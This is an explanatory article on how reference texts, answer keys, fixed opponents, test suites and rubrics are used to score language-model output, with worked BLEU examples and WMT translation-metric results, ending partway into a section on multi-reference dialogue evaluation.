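# References for measuring language-model output: whether one reference can capture quality across tasks

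## What a reference is and how it is checked against human preference

A language model is a program that writes text in answer to a request. Its developers need to know whether a new version answers better than the old one. The most direct way to find out is to have people read the answers, but this is slow and expensive and must be repeated for every version. An automatic measure is a cheaper procedure that gives an output a number, or picks the better of two outputs, without a person reading them. It usually compares outputs with a *reference*, which is anything the testers choose in advance to score outputs against, such as a professional translation, a list of correct answers or another model's answers.

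The practice took its present shape in machine translation. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, treated the collective judgment of human readers as the standard and rated an automatic measure by how closely its scores followed that judgment. Much later work on language models has kept this standard, but people now ask the same model for a translation, a summary, a poem and a working program. Does any one kind of reference reproduce human preference on all of these tasks? If none does, developers need to know which kind suits which task.

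### Five forms of reference

References come in five forms. The table gives an example of each for a question about the length of a leap year, except the test suite, whose example uses a request for a small program.

| Form | What the testers fix | Leap-year example | What gives the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | An example answer, by a person or a model | "A leap year has 366 days." | Similarity to the example |
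| Answer key | The correct answer | 366 | Agreement with the key |
| Fixed opponent | One model, or person, that every tested model faces | Another model's answer to the same question | Share of comparisons won |
| Test suite | Checks that run the output as a program | The year 2024 must return 366, and 1900 must return 365 | Checks passed |
| Rubric | A list of criteria, often with weights | "Gives 366" (5 points), "mentions 29 February" (2 points) | Points earned |

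A reference text is an example of a good answer, and an output may differ from it and still be good. An answer key is technically a reference text too, but testers count an output that contradicts it as an error. With a fixed opponent (also called an anchor or a baseline), a tested model scores only by beating the opponent, not by resembling it. Test suites and rubrics specify properties that a good answer should have, without giving an example answer.

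In practice, a scoring tool can combine different forms of reference. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) describes a tool for scoring translations in which a language model follows a rubric, lists each error with its type and severity, and gives a score from 0 to 100. Users can also add a reference translation.

Reference-free evaluation scores an output using only the task and the output itself, usually with a reward model or an LLM judge. Developers train a reward model on human preferences to give each response a number. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score an output or to choose the better of two. Both matter here mainly as baselines, because a reference takes effort to produce and has to improve on the results these tools achieve without one.

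### From a reference text to a number

The oldest measure still in wide use is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced for translation. It counts n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, that the output shares with the reference. The formula is

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + w_N log p_N)

where pₙ is the precision for runs of n words, the weights w add up to one, and BP is a penalty for short outputs. The standard version has N = 4 and equal weights, which makes the score the geometric mean of four precisions, multiplied by the penalty.

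The precision pₙ is the fraction of n-word runs in the output that also occur in the reference. Each distinct run is counted as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. This limit, called clipping, lowers the one-word precision of an output that repeats "leap" six times from 1 to 1/6 when the reference is "A leap year has 366 days".

Precision alone favors very short outputs. The two-word output "leap year" has perfect precision against the same reference, for both single words and word pairs. The brevity penalty (BP) corrects for this. If c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference, BP is 1 when c is greater than r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. For "leap year", c = 2 and r = 6, so BP is about 0.14.

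BLEU was designed for use with several references at once. A companion paper, *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), explains the rules. A run of words in the output may match any of the references, up to the highest number of times it appears in any single one, and r is the length of the reference closest in length to the output. If the references have 12, 15 and 17 words, a 12-word output incurs no penalty. The paper also explains that BLEU has no ordinary recall term, which would measure how much of the references the output covers, because different translators choose different words for the same thing. A good translation uses only one of those choices, and one that used them all would be bad.

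A small example shows the weakness of BLEU and why a second reference is useful. Here, BLEU compares only runs of one and two words and ignores capitals and punctuation. The reference is "A leap year has 366 days."

| Output | Matching words | Matching pairs | Score, one reference | Score, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leap year has 365 days | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| There are 366 days in a leap year | 5 of 8 | 3 of 7 | 0.52 | 1.0 |

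With one reference, the wrong answer scores higher than the right one. Both share five words and three word pairs with the reference, but the right answer is two words longer, and only for that reason are its matches divided by a larger number. The formula gives "366" no more weight than "has". Standard four-word BLEU does even worse. The right answer shares no run of four words with the reference, so p₄ and the whole score are zero, while the wrong answer scores 0.54. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies BLEU to single chat answers and smooths the counts to avoid such zeros.

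Adding "There are 366 days in a leap year" as a second reference raises the right answer's score to 1.0. The wrong answer stays at 0.71 because neither reference contains "365", so the two are now ranked correctly. But the second reference happens to match the right answer word for word. A third correct phrasing, "Leap years last 366 days", scores only 0.32 against the two references together, far below the wrong answer. Experiments are needed to determine how many references are enough.

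Other measures change what counts as a match, or who does the matching.

ROUGE, common for summaries, measures the share of the reference's runs that appear in the output, which is the reverse of precision. On single words, the two leap-year answers tie at 5 of 6. A variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. On this measure the wrong answer again scores higher, with 5 of 6 against 3 of 6.

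*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares tokens (words or pieces of words) by similarity instead of requiring identical words. A language model turns each token into a vector that depends on the sentence around it. Recall (R) is the highest cosine similarity between each reference token and any output token, averaged over the reference tokens. Precision (P) is calculated the same way with the two texts swapped, and the final score is 2PR/(P + R). The paper's motivating example is the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the latter is a paraphrase.

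Embedding similarity is coarser because it represents each whole text as one vector. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes the vector of a human-written answer and picks whichever of two model responses has the closer vector.

Learned metrics use a model trained on scores that people gave to earlier outputs. COMET-22, one of the baselines in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), predicts a human score from the source sentence, the translation and the reference. COMETKiwi, a related metric, does this without the reference. Learned metrics need human judgments for training, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such metrics may carry over poorly to new kinds of text.

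An LLM judge can also use a reference. Lyu and colleagues include the human-written answer in the judge's prompt and instruct the judge to refer to it when choosing between two responses or declaring a tie. Unlike a count of shared words, such a judge can overlook differences in wording but reject a response because one digit differs from the reference.

A model compared with a fixed opponent is scored by its win rate. A judge compares the model's answer to each prompt with the opponent's, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the win rate is the average. With 280 wins, 40 ties and 180 losses over 500 prompts, it is 0.60. Using a fixed opponent reduces the number of comparisons needed. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that the number of possible pairings grows with the square of the number of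 models. Twenty-two models make 231 pairings, but only 21 if one of them serves as the opponent for all the rest.

### How researchers test a measure

To test a measure, researchers need outputs that people have already judged. In the simplest test, they take pairs of responses to the same request and compute the human agreement rate, which is the share of pairs where the measure picks the response people preferred. A coin flip gets 50% if there are no ties, but the right baseline is sometimes higher. Chang and colleagues took about 900 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and found that always picking the longer answer agreed with the users 65.1% of the time. A measure that reached 65% on those pairs would therefore be no better than choosing by length alone.

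This baseline also depends on the dataset. Lyu and colleagues built a set of 1,752 pairs with equal numbers of responses that were longer and shorter than the opposing one, and let annotators declare ties. The same rule agreed with people only 43.1% of the time on that set. Agreement rates from different datasets are therefore weak evidence of which measure is better.

Cohen's kappa deals with part of this problem. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them picks each option:

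kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose people prefer model A's response in 80% of pairs. A judge that always picks A, without reading anything, agrees with them 80% of the time but has a kappa of zero. Raw agreement can also mislead in less extreme, real cases. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), two LLM judges agreed with the majority of expert annotators on overall preference at nearly the same rate, 75.3% for GPT-5-Thinking and 73.9% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement of roughly 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

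No measure can agree with everyone when people disagree among themselves. Lyu and colleagues collected four human judgments on each pair of responses and used a leave-one-out method. They set one judgment aside, check whether the measure picked the same response as the majority of the other three, and average the results over all four choices of which judgment to set aside. For the human figure, they compare the judgment they set aside, instead of the measure's choice, with that majority. Individuals agreed with the majority of the other three 67.0% of the time. Across eleven kinds of task, this figure ranged from 59.5% on open questions to 74.3% on numerical reasoning. The best combination of automatic methods reached 69.4%.

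A machine can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If three of the four people prefer response A, a method that picks A matches the majority of the remaining three whichever person is left out, so it scores 100%. The people score 75%, because the dissenter misses. If the four split two against two, leaving out any one person produces a majority for the response that person rejected. The people then score zero, and a method scores 50% whichever response it picks. So 67.0% is what a typical individual achieves, and the highest score a method could reach is somewhere above that, but below 100% if some votes split evenly.

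*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) cites earlier findings of this kind, in which LLM judges seemed to outperform people on the items that people disagreed about most. To address this, it groups items by how much the human raters agree and compares the judge with a held-out human rater within each group. On three software tasks (summaries of code, descriptions of code changes, and ratings of readability), the best judges from the original studies scored below that human baseline overall.

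How much people disagree depends a lot on the question. The Tencent Hunyuan Team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations from 0 to 100, and the scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.57 points. English translation experts then revised the annotators' scores and averaged them into a gold standard. Yet on pairs of translations of the same source, the annotators matched that standard only 54.7% of the time on average.

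*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) used a narrower yes-or-no question, whether a response commits a particular violation. Pairs of annotators agreed in 88.9% of cases (kappa 0.76), and an LLM judge agreed with annotators in 86.7% (kappa 0.71), so the judge was nearly as good as another person. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also found, for some translation tasks, that agreement between models and people was indistinguishable from agreement between people, but both were low. A claim that a measure has reached human agreement should therefore also give the level of agreement between people.

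### Single responses and whole systems

Everything so far concerns single responses, but developers often want to know which of several systems is best overall. The test is then whether the measure ranks the systems in the same order as people do. The usual statistic is Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Four systems make six pairs, so if the rankings differ on one of them, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

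A measure that judges individual responses poorly can still rank systems well, because averaging over many prompts reduces random error. Suppose people prefer system A to system B on 350 of 500 prompts, and a measure matches their preference on any given prompt only 60% of the time. The measure should then score A higher on about 270 prompts. If its errors are independent, it ranks A above B about 96% of the time. A consistent bias toward long answers breaks that condition because it repeats the same error across prompts, and adding more prompts does not correct it.

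Translation research reports the two kinds of agreement separately. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared dozens of measures at WMT, a yearly conference that runs competitions in machine translation and its evaluation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored translations without a reference, came first at ranking systems. It got 0.849 on a statistic that compares a measure's ranking of each pair of systems with the human one. For ordering translations of a single passage, it got 0.489 and was in the 18th rank group. A simple measure called chrF, which counts runs of characters shared with a reference, was well behind GPT-4.1 on systems, with 0.789, but near the top on single passages, with 0.554.

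This had changed by 2026. In that year's figures, as reproduced by the Tencent Hunyuan Team, GPT-5.6 Sol beats chrF on both single passages (0.735 against 0.601) and systems (0.920 against 0.890). The organizers had changed the statistic for single passages by then, so the scores do not show how much of the reversal is due to better models.

A measure's correlation with human ratings also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality, because measures separate good outputs from terrible ones more easily than good from better. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared automatic measures with expert scores on machine translations of the ancient physician Galen. On a text where nearly all the translations were good (expert scores averaged 95.2, with a standard deviation of 4.8), no automatic measure correlated significantly with the expert scores.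 On another text, where quality varied widely (an average of 79.9, with a standard deviation of 26.2), BERTScore reached a correlation of 0.85.

BLEU's reputation came from results such as the 0.99 correlation with human judges that Papineni and colleagues reported for Chinese-to-English translation. That correlation covered only five translators, three programs from the early 2000s and two people. With so few data points, and probably a wide gap between the people and the programs, a high correlation was much easier to get than it would be among today's leading systems.

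Which kind of agreement matters depends on the use. Someone choosing between two systems can tolerate many wrong judgments of single answers, provided the errors cancel out. Chang and colleagues use BLEU as a reward, so the score of each answer guides the model's training and the relevant figure is agreement on single responses.

### How a reference fails

The leap-year example is a mild case of the one-to-many problem: one request can have many good answers, most of them unlike the reference, even when the reference is flawless. In 2002, Papineni identified this as the main difficulty of automatic evaluation, because a sentence has many correct translations that differ in word choice and order. The range of good answers is far wider for a language model. A question about the length of a year has one correct answer, which can be phrased naturally in a few dozen ways. But a request for a poem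 has no single correct answer, as Chang and colleagues note of creative writing in general, and two excellent poems may have hardly a phrase in common.

A reference can also be wrong. If the leap-year reference had read "A leap year has 365 days", the wrong answer would have scored 1.0 and the right one 0.38, even with a measure that handled paraphrase better. Errors are common even in professional references. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) examined the error annotations from the WMT campaigns of 2022 to 2024 and found at least one marked error in 19% to 87% of the human reference segments, depending on the language pair.

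A reference may also be correct but worse than the output. When the measure is similarity, a copy of the reference gets the highest possible score, so a translation that improves on the reference tends to lose points for the improvement. If the reference is instead a fixed opponent that the output is compared against, the better answer can win. This problem hardly mattered when machines translated badly, but Kim and colleagues report that in the 2024 campaign the human reference ranked first in none of the three language pairs.

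## Translation: human references that systems now outrank

When machine translations were clearly worse than human ones, researchers worried more about the style of the references than about errors in them. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) showed that standard references favor *translationese*, the stilted wording that comes from staying close to the source sentence. A system that translates just as literally shares more runs of words with such a reference than a system that writes naturally. The systems ranked differently when scored against paraphrased references, which keep the meaning but change the wording. The study also questioned whether using several references per sentence, as BLEU allows, still helped in evaluating the best systems of the time.

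References cost money, so testers have to choose between better ones and more of them. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, studied how this choice affects scores for single segments (sentences or short passages). They advise against using low-quality references and against spending the whole budget on either quality or quantity.

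Earlier results conflict on how much a poor reference hurts. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two rounds of the WMT metrics competition. In 2020 the organizers found that reference quality made little difference to a measure's agreement with people, but in 2023 they found that low-quality references could do dramatic damage.

References can also bias human raters, and Kim and colleagues list several studies of this. Fomicheva and Specia (2016) gave raters different references and found that the ranking of systems depended on which one the raters had seen. Ma and colleagues (2017) found that raters with poor references were more biased and agreed less with each other, while good references improved agreement, especially among raters who knew only one of the two languages. This matters when testing a measure against human ratings, because the two may agree only because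 they rely on the same flawed reference. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* that annotators in WMT's most detailed rating scheme avoid this problem by working from the source text without a reference.

### Where the human translation ranks

In that scheme, called MQM, professional translators mark every error in a translation and grade its severity. A minor error usually adds 1 point and a major one 5, so lower totals are better. WMT's annotators also mark errors in the human reference, just as they do for each system's output. Kim and colleagues used these annotations to find where the reference ranked each year.

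| Year | Languages | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1 of 16 (a second reference: 3) | 30% (second: 36%) |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1 of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1 of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1 of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12 of 16 | 87% |
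| 2024 | English to German | 6 and 9 of 19 (two references) | 42% and 48% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8 of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2 of 15 | 32% |

The human reference came first in five of the six language pairs of 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. The share of segments with errors indicates quality less reliably than the rank does. The English-to-Chinese reference of 2022 came first with errors in 86% of its segments, while the Spanish reference of 2024 came eighth with errors in 19%. Much of this spread comes from how strictly the annotators worked. In the two language pairs where the highest share of reference segments had errors, the annotators also marked the most errors in the machine translations.

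In 2024, the best system beat the better reference by only 0.13 to 0.43 points per segment, less than the penalty for one minor error. Lavie and colleagues report that in 2025 the reference was alone in the top group for five language pairs, including English to Arabic and English to Icelandic, but ranked about tenth of 19 for English to Russian. Kanojia and colleagues found that human translations written from scratch came first overall in the 2026 human evaluation. Harder texts may partly explain these results, since in 2025 the organizers began to select passages that an automatic estimator rated as difficult. Whether systems outrank the reference therefore depends on the language and the text, and testers can no longer assume that the reference is better.

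### Planting errors in references

Kim and colleagues damaged good references to find out how a wrong reference affects a score. They added seven kinds of error to post-edited translations (machine output that people had corrected) of 705 English segments into German, Chinese and Korean. Native speakers compared the clean and damaged versions in a sample of 300 per language. They preferred the clean version in 99.8% of cases and judged the rest to be ties.

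Each measure then scored the same machine translation twice, once against the clean reference and once against the damaged one. The *violation rate* is the share of segments where the damaged reference gives the higher score:

violation rate = (segments where score with damaged reference > score with clean reference) / (all segments)

It should be close to zero. In the table, chrF and BERTScore compare the translation only with the reference. xCOMET and MetricX-24 are learned metrics that also take the source sentence as input, so in principle they can detect a wrong reference.

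| Planted error | Example of a damaged reference | chrF | BERTScore | xCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | "I ahve a book" | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Untranslated words | "He bought ein Auto" | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong language | "Está agotado" for "He is tired" | 0% | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| Neighboring sentence in its place | "He couldn't get up" for "He is tired" | 0% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
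| Neighboring sentence added | "He is tired. He couldn't get up." | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Meaning reversed | "The drug did not improve symptoms" | 6% | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Name swapped | "Pablo Picasso's painting" for "Vicente Siso's painting" | 98% | 95% | 27% | 23% |

Most kinds of damage to the reference lower the score, as they should, but the learned metrics have trouble with a reference in the wrong language. MetricX-24, which scores from 0 to 25, deducted only 0.8 points on average for this, compared with 7.1 when a neighboring sentence replaced the reference. Kim and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of the multilingual models inside these metrics.

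Swapped names were by far the most likely errors to leave a reference scoring below the translation. For the learned metrics, this happened most often when the reference contained few swapped names. MetricX-24 scored the translation higher in 30% of segments with the fewest swapped names and 12% of segments with the most. Kim and colleagues find this worrying because 87% of the real reference segments with a marked name error contain exactly one.

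The chrF figure is questionable, though. If a translation has the right name, replacing that name in the reference removes shared characters, so chrF should fall. Instead it rose by an average of 43 points out of 100. That seems possible only if the rest of the damaged reference was closer to the translation than the clean reference was. The paper's German example supports this, because its clean reference and its swapped-name version differ in more than the name. chrF also rose most when the fewest names were swapped (49 points, against 33 when the most were swapped), as one would expect if the new wording raised the score and each swap lowered it. The 98% is therefore probably due in large part to how the test was constructed, and the rates for the learned metrics may be too high for the same reason.

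A second test used naturally occurring errors. WMT 2024 had two human references for English to German, so Kim and colleagues treated one as a translation and scored it against the other. They kept the 288 segments where the translation had no marked error. chrF averaged 59.9 where the reference was also clean and 52.2 where it was flawed, and xCOMET fell from 0.961 to 0.910. But COMETKiwi, which never uses the reference, also fell, from 0.963 to 0.895, so the segments with flawed references were probably just harder to translate. Kim and colleagues also report that chrF's correlation with human scores fell from 0.14 to −0.16. This result is hard to interpret because human scores barely differ among translations with no marked errors.

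To test whether such errors change which system wins, Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems (36 pairs) with clean and with damaged references. Swapped names reversed the order of six to eight pairs under chrF, depending on the language, and one to three under MetricX-24. References in the wrong language reversed at most one pair under chrF and three or four under MetricX-24. The other five kinds of error never reversed more than two pairs.

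Real references should do less harm than the damaged ones in this test. The test damaged every reference, whereas the three WMT datasets that record name errors separately had a median of about 24 such errors per thousand reference segments. The test also compthe resulting ranking with the clean-reference ranking, not a human one, so a reversed pair shows that the ranking is unstable but not that it got worse.

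Kim and colleagues tried to fix the scores by combining each learned metric with a reference-free version of itself. Averaging the two scores cannot change the violation rate, because the reference-free score is the same in both conditions. When the fewest names were swapped, taking the lower score cut xCOMET's violation rate from 38% to 21%, but it used the reference-free score, and so ignored the reference, in 55% to 80% of segments.

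### What a reference added in 2025

Some developers have stopped using references. For example, *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a Cohere translation model, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge without references, on the grounds that learned metrics such as xCOMET and MetricX no longer track human ratings well. However, the subtitle of the WMT findings by Lavie and colleagues ends with "References Still Help".

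Their competition covered 16 language pairs, and the table compares measures on the 14 for which professionals translated the references from scratch. The figure for systems shows how well a measure agrees with the human ranking of each pair of systems, taking into account how certain each difference is. The figure for segments is the share of pairs of translations of the same segment for which the measure agrees with the raters on which translation is better, or that the two are tied.

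| Measure | How it works | Reference? | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of word vectors | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Shared runs of characters | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of word vectors | Yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 | Learned metric | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned metric | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | Learned metric | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
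| COMETKiwi | Learned metric | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| TASER | LLM judge (OpenAI's o3) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | LLM judge (OpenAI's o3) | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GEMBA-v2 | LLM judge (GPT-4.1 mini) | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |

Other metrics showed the same contrast as GPT-4.1 and chrF, described earlier. LLM judges, most of them working without a reference, did best at ranking systems, while simple comparisons against a reference did best on single segments. The organizers also ran a control called Sentinel-cand, which scores a translation without using the source or a reference. It reached 0.494 on segments, slightly above GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1 was no better at ordering single translations even though it had the source.

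These rows differ in much more than the reference, so the fairest evidence comes from measures that have versions with and without one. A reference raised MetricX-25 by 0.046 on systems and 0.015 on segments, and TASER by 0.013 and 0.050. But on two language pairs that had no references, the TASER version listed as using one still beat the other by 0.028 on systems and 0.035 on segments. The two versions must differ in some other way, which could account for much of TASER's apparent gain from references.

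In a cleaner test, Juraska and colleagues trained one variant of MetricX-25 on a mix of examples with and without a reference, so that the same model can score in either mode. On the 2024 data, adding the reference usually helped this metric slightly. Depending on the languages, it changed segment-level accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.1 percentage points and system-level accuracy by between −0.7 and +1.3.

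One reason chrF, a character-matching metric from 2015, beat metrics trained on years of human ratings is that developers now train translation systems to score well on learned metrics but have little reason to do the same for chrF. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems that had probably been trained this way, COMET-22's system-level score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's stayed at about 0.79. The organizers also point to longer and harder texts and a wider range of languages, but say the result needs more analysis. The 2026 findings, which *Hy-MT3* cites, have the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", so the ranking of metrics may have changed since.

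Dropping the reference does not remove the old bias toward literal wording. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that works without references. It gave post-edited machine translations an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, and human translations from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The paper suggests that the judge may reward polished text over first drafts, or that it may penalize translators who depart from the structure of the source. Human ratings released later put the translations from scratch first, which makes the first explanation less likely. If the second is right, translationese has the same advantage with this judge as it had with BLEU's references. Adding a reference does not reliably fix an LLM judge either. Huang and colleagues (2024), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that such judges rely too much on the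 reference and too little on the source, which is more dangerous when the reference is an incorrect answer key.

### References made from machine translations

WMT (2026) made references optional for its 2026 evaluation task and announced that any it supplied would be post-edited machine output or *pseudo-references*, which are machine translations used as references. Kanojia and colleagues built the pseudo-references for 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human reference.

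They first collected candidate translations of 3,277 documents from seven models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five smaller models with downloadable weights, some of them specialized for translation. The prompts included the organizers' own instruction and versions that asked for an analysis of the source first, gave five sample translations, or described the video or image that came with the text. The 26 combinations of model and prompt produced about 80,000 translations.

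Three reference-free metrics (MetricX-24, CometKiwi and xCOMET) then scored every candidate. An initial selection method ranked each document's candidates by MetricX-24 and by CometKiwi, and kept the one with the best average rank. If a document contained markup, such as a web page's paragraph tags, only candidates that preserved it were eligible.

A language-identification program flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected documents as being in the wrong language. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian, and 63 of the 198 meant to be in Belarusian were in Ukrainian or Russian. Nine of the 154 were false alarms because the program confuses Indonesian with the closely related Malay, which leaves 145 real cases.

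These failures happened because the metrics scored wrong translations above correct ones. In one document, a transcript of film dialogue, a fluent translation into Russian instead of Kazakh had a MetricX error score of 1.65, while the best correct Kazakh translation had 2.58 (lower is better). The Russian text also scored better on the other two metrics, so no weighting of the three would have rejected it. Choosing the candidate most similar to the other top-scoring ones still left 87 documents flagged, because several models had made the same mistake and their translations raised each other's similarity scores.

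The final selection method therefore subtracts a penalty for the wrong language. It converts each candidate's MetricX score to a standard score z, the number of standard deviations by which the candidate is better than the average for that document, and computes

final score = z − 3p

where p is the language program's confidence that the text is in the wrong language, or zero if the language is right. The Russian translation of the film dialogue had z = 0.82 and p = 1, so it fell to −2.18. The Kazakh one kept its 0.71 and won. With this penalty, no selected document was in a language the program considered wrong.

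Kanojia and colleagues relied on MetricX because it had agreed best with human rankings of systems in 2025. The agreement was still weak. Kendall's tau was 0.12 for xCOMET, 0.17 for CometKiwi and only 0.29 for MetricX. They used xCOMET only to break near-ties, choosing the candidate with the fewest critical errors. On single segments, all three metrics identified the better of two translations only 56% to 58% of the time.

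In the last step, GPT-5.5 edited the selections to repair them, but with the early prompts it rewrote more than 99% of the documents, including passages that were already right. The final pipeline accepted an edit only if it fixed the language or, for the worst 5% of selections in each language pair, scored at least as well on MetricX. Only 29 edited documents went into the final set.

WMT's raters later scored these references from 0 to 100, together with the competing systems. The references averaged 75.8 points over segments, which placed them thirteenth of 44. Where the pipeline had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, the reference was at most 2.1 points behind any of the six strongest systems and slightly ahead of two of them. Where it had kept one by a smaller open model, the reference was 14 to 17 points behind all six, and about 24 behind on spoken texts. Gemini's entry scored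 almost the same on both groups of texts (82.8 and 82.5), so the second group was not harder to translate. MetricX's scores for the smaller models had been too high. Kanojia and colleagues estimate that the references would have scored about 81 if the pipeline had always kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini.

### Ranking outputs that are better than the reference

A reference can be useful for ranking systems even when a dozen of them outscore it. Kanojia and colleagues tested this on 1,363 segments that had both a pseudo-reference and a human translation made from scratch. Raters gave the human translations 83.7 points on average and the pseudo-references 78.0. But when chrF ranked 30 systems against each set, Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.83 using the pseudo-references and 0.82 using the human translations.

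A reference can still rank two systems correctly when one of them is better than the reference. Suppose a text contains 100 names, numbers and terms, each of which a translation gets right or wrong. System A gets 95 right, system B gets 85, and the reference gets 90. If the errors are independent and two wrong answers never match, A should agree with the reference on 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the items and B on 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%. The reference's errors reduce both systems' expected scores by 10%, so A's lead shrinks only from 10 points to 9.

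Now suppose B makes all ten of the reference's errors too. B then matches the reference on 95 items, the 85 that both get right and the ten that both get wrong. If A's five errors are on other items, A matches on only 85. The worse system scores ten points higher because it shares the reference's errors, even though the reference is as accurate as before.

GPT-5.5 may be a case of this. It wrote 23% of the pseudo-references and had the highest chrF score against the full set, but human raters put it eighth. The overall tau of 0.83 could hide such an error because one misplaced system affects only a few of the pairs. Kanojia and colleagues recorded which model wrote each reference, so a tester can leave out references written by a competing system's own model family. A system's output can also match the style of references from an unrelated source, as literal translations matched the stilted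 references of 2020.

Even without shared errors, a poor reference means testers need more text to tell which of two similar systems is better, because it shrinks the difference between their scores while chance differences in wording add as much noise as before. This may explain why the 2025 figures are less favorable than those from the test with pseudo-references. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where the human reference ranked first with three where it ranked around the middle. In those three, agreement with human judgments of systems was 0.152 lower for chrF and 0.151 lower for BLEU. Harder languages probably don't fully explain the drop, since GPT-4.1, which used no reference, lost only 0.030, and several other reference-free judges did better on those three pairs than on the others. The comparison covers only eight language pairs, but it suggests that good average performance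 across 30 systems doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking of the few a developer is choosing between.

Reference errors can't average out over a single segment, so a wrong date in the reference favors translations with the same error, as in the leap-year example. A developer who uses similarity to that reference as a training reward will reinforce the error. Similarity alone also can't show that a system has become better than its reference, however much text is scored. That requires judging both against the source, as WMT's annotators do when they mark errors in the human and machine translations.

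## Conversation and summaries: how many references are enough

A translation largely has to keep the meaning of its source sentence, so good translations differ mainly in wording. Good replies in a conversation can differ completely in both wording and meaning. When a caller reports a break-in, for example, an emergency operator can ask when it happened, ask whether anyone is hurt, or promise to send someone. Summaries fall in between, because the writer is limited to what the article contains but still chooses what to leave out. An obvious way to account for this variety in conversation and summaries is to collect more references.

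### Five replies instead of one

Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, added more reference replies to DailyDialog, a set of everyday English conversations. They cut 1,000 conversations off at each turn, which gave 6,740 contexts with one original reply each. Paid workers then wrote four more replies to each context and were told to make them diverse. In a sample of 100 contexts, other workers rated 92% of the new replies as appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals.

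To test the references, the researchers took 100 contexts and obtained five replies to each, four from dialogue programs of the time and one from a person. Workers rated every reply from 1 to 5. The automatic score of a reply was its similarity to the closest reference:

score(y, R) = max d(y, r), over all r in R

where y is the reply, R is the set of references and d is any similarity measure. The table shows the Spearman correlation between these scores and the human ratings. Like Kendall's tau, it compares two orderings.

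| Measure | What it compares | One reference | Five references |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | Runs of one and two words | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | Runs of up to four words | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence of words | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | Words, allowing for synonyms and different endings | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Vector Extrema | Vectors for whole sentences | 0.19 | 0.28 |

One of the contexts shows where the improvement comes from. A restaurant customer asks for the check, and a program replies "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you", which human raters gave 5 out of 5. The original reference, "ok, how was everything?", has almost nothing in common with that reply, so its BLEU-2 score was 0.03. Adding four new references, including "i'll get it right away" and "i'll be right back with it", raised the score to 0.33.

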